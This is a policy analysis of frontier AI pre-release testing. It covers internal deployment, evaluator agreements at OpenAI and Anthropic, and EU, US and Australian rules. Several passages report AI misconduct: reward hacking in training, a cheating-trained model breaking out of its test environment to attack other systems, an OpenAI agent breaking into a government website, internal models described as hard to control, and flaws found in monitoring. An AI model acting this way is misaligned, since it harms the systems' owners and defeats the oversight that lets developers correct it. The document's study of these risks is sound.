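An AI model that can act on other computers while it is still in the laboratory could hurt people before its release. People usually argue for testing before release on the assumption that a product can't hurt anyone until it is released. That assumption is less sound for such a model than for a drug, which does no harm while it is locked in a cabinet.

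After the July attack, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argues that a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. Apollo would gain from more testing inside companies, but the incidents clearly support his argument about harm that a model does by itself.

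Companies also use new models for their own work, often before anyone has tested them thoroughly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan also suggested that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they use the models internally.

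Some of these models may never reach the public. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release this model and has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The chats in that headline took place over eleven months, until April 2026, and show that many people besides a company's researchers can use a model before or outside a public release.

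But Hobbhahn's claim goes too far if it also covers misuse. A criminal needs access to a model before he can use it against a hospital, and release gives millions of people access at once. Release is still a decisive moment for that kind of harm, and publishing the weights is even more decisive.

Restricting access to a model doesn't keep out every unauthorized user. In April, a small group in a private online forum reportedly got access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the report to Bloomberg, whose source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. A leak to a few people is still far less dangerous than a public release, but a restricted model needs protection against theft as well as a list of approved users.

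### Models that stay inside

In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) writes that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills also reports that these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

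The report is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, which is a lot for one news story, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with their account. But the report doesn't give the number of employees who hold this view or describe the tests, so outsiders can't judge whether the models are as hard to control as the sources claim. Some of the sources also disagree about whether the problem can be fixed.

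In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Keeping a model inside the company that developed it would protect the public from most misuse, but it would not stop the model from attacking other systems during a test. It could also leave the strongest models with the least outside scrutiny, because outside testers who see models only just before release would never see the ones a developer doesn't release.

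### Checks during training

One alternative is to test models during training, when a developer can still undo what a model has learned. In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was *reward hacking* (earning rewards in training without doing the intended task). The company went back to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks and continued, losing three days of training. If it had found the problem just before release, the repair would probably have taken much longer, and there would have been more pressure to leave the problem unfixed.

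Anthropic has some evidence that such problems matter outside training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the same model without this training did not behave as badly. It is therefore plausible that catching reward hacking early prevents some attacks, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

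Checking during training has its own difficulties. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems. Monitoring can also backfire if training rewards a model for avoiding detection, so Anthropic designed its new training monitor not to encourage this. A model halfway through training may lack abilities it will have by the end, so early tests can't replace later ones.

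A stricter approach is to require a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that an activity is safe enough, before a large training run. OpenAI moved in this direction in August, when it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it did smaller runs, tested its safeguards and gathered evidence about the models' behaviour. Requiring a safety case means the developer has to show that a run is safe enough before paying for it. However, evidence from small runs may not hold for a larger one, particularly if new behaviour appears only in more capable models. The developer also judges its own argument unless somebody outside can examine it.

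### Evaluators inside the company

To examine such an argument, outsiders need to see training records and internal tests as well as a finished model. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give them "employee-like access". OpenAI had already tried a small version of this in the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and that the two found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

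On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, with OpenAI able to request removal of confidential details |
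| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

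Apollo's terms protect its independence in some ways. OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused.

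Critics say this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively, which may well deter employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

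Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat. They may hold a grievance, but they have relevant experience. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

The criticism is right about the pledge, since an employee can normally read internal messages and talk to colleagues without permission. The agreements still give outsiders far more access than a short test of a finished model does, including access to copies of models in training, training data and monitoring records. They also allow more time. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)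 quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Greenblatt's complaint was public.

Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can offer broader terms, at least for investigating particular incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale fear OpenAI's limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. OpenAI does not ask evaluators in any of its four agreements to check whether it keeps its own safety commitments.

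## Who can require testing before release?

Of the European, American and Australian rules in the table below, only the European Union's AI Act both requires companies to test their most capable models and lets a public authority make them withdraw one. American states mostly require companies to publish an account of their own testing. The US federal government asks companies to cooperate, but in June it used export-control law to force one to switch off two models.

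| Rule | What it demands | Can anyone stop a release under it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, with records for the authorities | Yes, though usually after the model is on sale | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure of the company's own assessments | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosure and registration | Only if the company has not registered | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
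| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Disclosure, and an annual outside audit from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Cooperation | No | None |
| Federal testing agreements | Cooperation | No | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Cooperation, including an outside auditor | No | None |
| Australia's proposed law | Independent evaluation | Not decided | "Significant", but not yet set |

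### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results. The preamble says developers should do this especially before a model first goes on the market. The Act sets no minimum testing period and no score that a model must reach.

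These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to source code, model weights and internal systems, according to Jordan Mills's *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (2026). Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

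But a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. If the Commission objects after an open-weight model is out, it cannot retrieve the copies.

The Code of Practice, which suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model. They also agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign in 2025, which the Act allows if a company can show compliance another way.

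### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government the power to check their claims. One aim is to ease the evidence dilemma by collecting information that later laws can use. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

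New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that forbade a large developer to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a replacement without that ban and with lower penalties, and signed it in March 2026. The replacement follows California's approach, but *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, also bars a large developer from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the costs. This could keep a company that does not file out of New York, but the state does not judge whether the model is safe.

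The Illinois law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it acts on that decision. The company therefore largely decides how much testing the law requires. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results "before, or concurrently with" the release, as companies usually do already in their system cards.

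The outside audit is Illinois's main addition to California's model, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and gets access to unredacted documents. It reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, but does not have to test the model. The company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If a company weakens its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, the law requires it only to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

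The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the misuse that has worried people most. It covers expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The firewall attacker of early 2026 directed the AI services himself, so his conduct would probably not qualify.

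The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. However, large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

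The penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the maximum penalty in Illinois as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue. The laws may still influence companies through publicity, lawsuits and the risk of being caught making a false statement, which the Illinois law forbids.

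### What Washington asks for

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He also told them to build a classified benchmark of models' skill at cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

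Those 30 days come before the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a pathogen.

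The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or permits. Officials therefore can't use the order as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't prevent Congress from creating one. Three months later the administration still had not published the framework, and a coalition of advocates asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

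The government also has testing agreements with individual companies through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then but had no permanent legal standing.

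The centre has since lost some of its independence. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they put the executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It did publish its view of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September. By November it had a new name, CAISSI, and no permanent leader. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

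On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A law firm's article on Mondaq suggested that the voluntary order might be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stayed out would risk damage to their reputations and closer scrutiny from national security officials. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed how much pressure it could apply.

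On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards that exposed the models' hacking abilities. Two weeks after the order, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

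The legal basis was doubtful. The department had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter had given no details of the concern. The company believed that the technique found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

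### Australia's proposal

Australia plans to go further than the American states. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies operating in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations.

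The announcement followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website with Medicare statistics. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* says the proposal would require companies to report "misaligned behavior" quickly. An incident could therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says a government review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

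The government has not published a bill. It has not said which companies the law would cover, whether evaluation must come before release, or whether the regulator could block a model. As of July, it expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

### Would companies wait if the others did?

A law could require companies only to test their models and report the results, or it could give an authority a fixed period to object to a release. It could also require a licence, in which case a company would have to wait for the authority's approval. The case for making any of these compulsory rests largely on competition.

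Suppose two companies each choose between testing first and releasing immediately. The illustrative numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | 3 | 0 |
| Company releases at once | 2 | 1 |

The company does best by testing if its rival tests, and by releasing if its rival doesn't. It will therefore test only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. With more companies, it is harder to be confident that all the others will test. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 80% likely to test, the chance that all five do is only 33%. All six companies might release immediately even if they would all prefer that everyone tested.

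In this situation a law mainly reassures each company that its rival will wait, and a modest penalty may be enough. But if releasing early while the rival waits is worth 4 instead of 2, a company gains by releasing whatever the rival does. Companies then won't keep promises to wait, and the penalty has to be larger than the gain. The company in the earlier illustration saved $20 million by skipping tests, so a law that required the tests but set a fine of $1 million would not have changed its decision.

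The companies' policies look more like the first case. Anthropic and OpenAI both make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do, and both have delayed models voluntarily. That is limited evidence, since a company that expects its competitors not to wait may say, for that very reason, that it would wait if they did. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, argued in October that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies face competitive pressure, according to a Russian news report, *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026).

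Companies could reassure each other without a law, for instance by letting outside auditors confirm that everyone has tested. The White House accord is a step in that direction, but any company can leave it without a penalty, and it doesn't bind competitors that never signed. A waiting period set by law would also delay every covered company equally. The median leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, so a company that waited 30 days alone would lose more than half of that time.

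### The cost to small developers

A fixed testing cost is a bigger burden for a small company. If testing costs $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 2% of it on testing, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.02%. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep out new competitors, which is a reason to be cautious when they ask for regulation.

The state laws largely avoid this problem by exempting companies with less revenue from their main duties. But a limit that protects small companies can also exempt dangerous models. Pilz and colleagues cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every nine months. If that applied to language models, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years, below both the Illinois and the EU limits. The limits would also not cover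 a small model specialised for biology.

The NSA's benchmark avoids this problem, at least for cyberattacks, because it measures ability directly. But developers can't study a classified test or challenge how it works. If a test is published, a company can train its model to do well or badly on it. The best compromise is probably to run a cheap first check on every model trained above a low limit, and expensive tests only on models that do well on that check.

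### Political misuse

A government that can approve models can use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who warned that letting officials help choose early users could lead to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". After Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, a move that a federal judge called "Orwellian".

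These events are good evidence that the risk is real. But they happened without a licensing law, and the government used other powers. A law could limit the government's discretion by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. It could also let a company release its model if the authority missed its deadline, as the American drug law of 1938 did for drugs. Such limits would have helped Anthropic in June, when it received a letter that gave no details.

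Legal limits work only if officials and courts respect them. They are also harder to apply when the evidence is secret, and a court may take months to correct a mistake. These weaknesses are a strong argument against an open-ended licensing system run by people who answer directly to a president. They are a much weaker argument against requiring companies to test their models and show the results to several independent bodies, because no single body could block a release.

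Any of these systems would also need skilled testers. After the Australian announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where those people were in the plan. An authority without enough testers would either hold up releases or approve models it had barely examined.

### Models from abroad

A national law can apply to a foreign company that wants to sell in the country, as the EU's does, but it is hard to enforce against a developer that only publishes weights from abroad. If the United States required a licence to release a model, Z.ai could still publish its next one from Beijing, and Americans could download it. Licensing would delay American companies' releases, and a long delay could use up much of their lead, because the best open-weight models are about four months behind on many cyber tests.

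This is a good reason to keep any compulsory delay short. Testing is still justified because dangerous capabilities have usually appeared first in the leading closed models, nearly all of which come from a few American companies. A law requiring these companies to test would give defenders earlier warning of such capabilities, even if it couldn't control foreign models that later had them. Governments can also regulate companies that host open-weight models for customers, since the largest ones are too big for most people to run at home, though a determined criminal could still rent computers in another country.

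Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was willing to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing, although no American law required the delay. One short delay is weak evidence that Chinese developers would accept a common standard.
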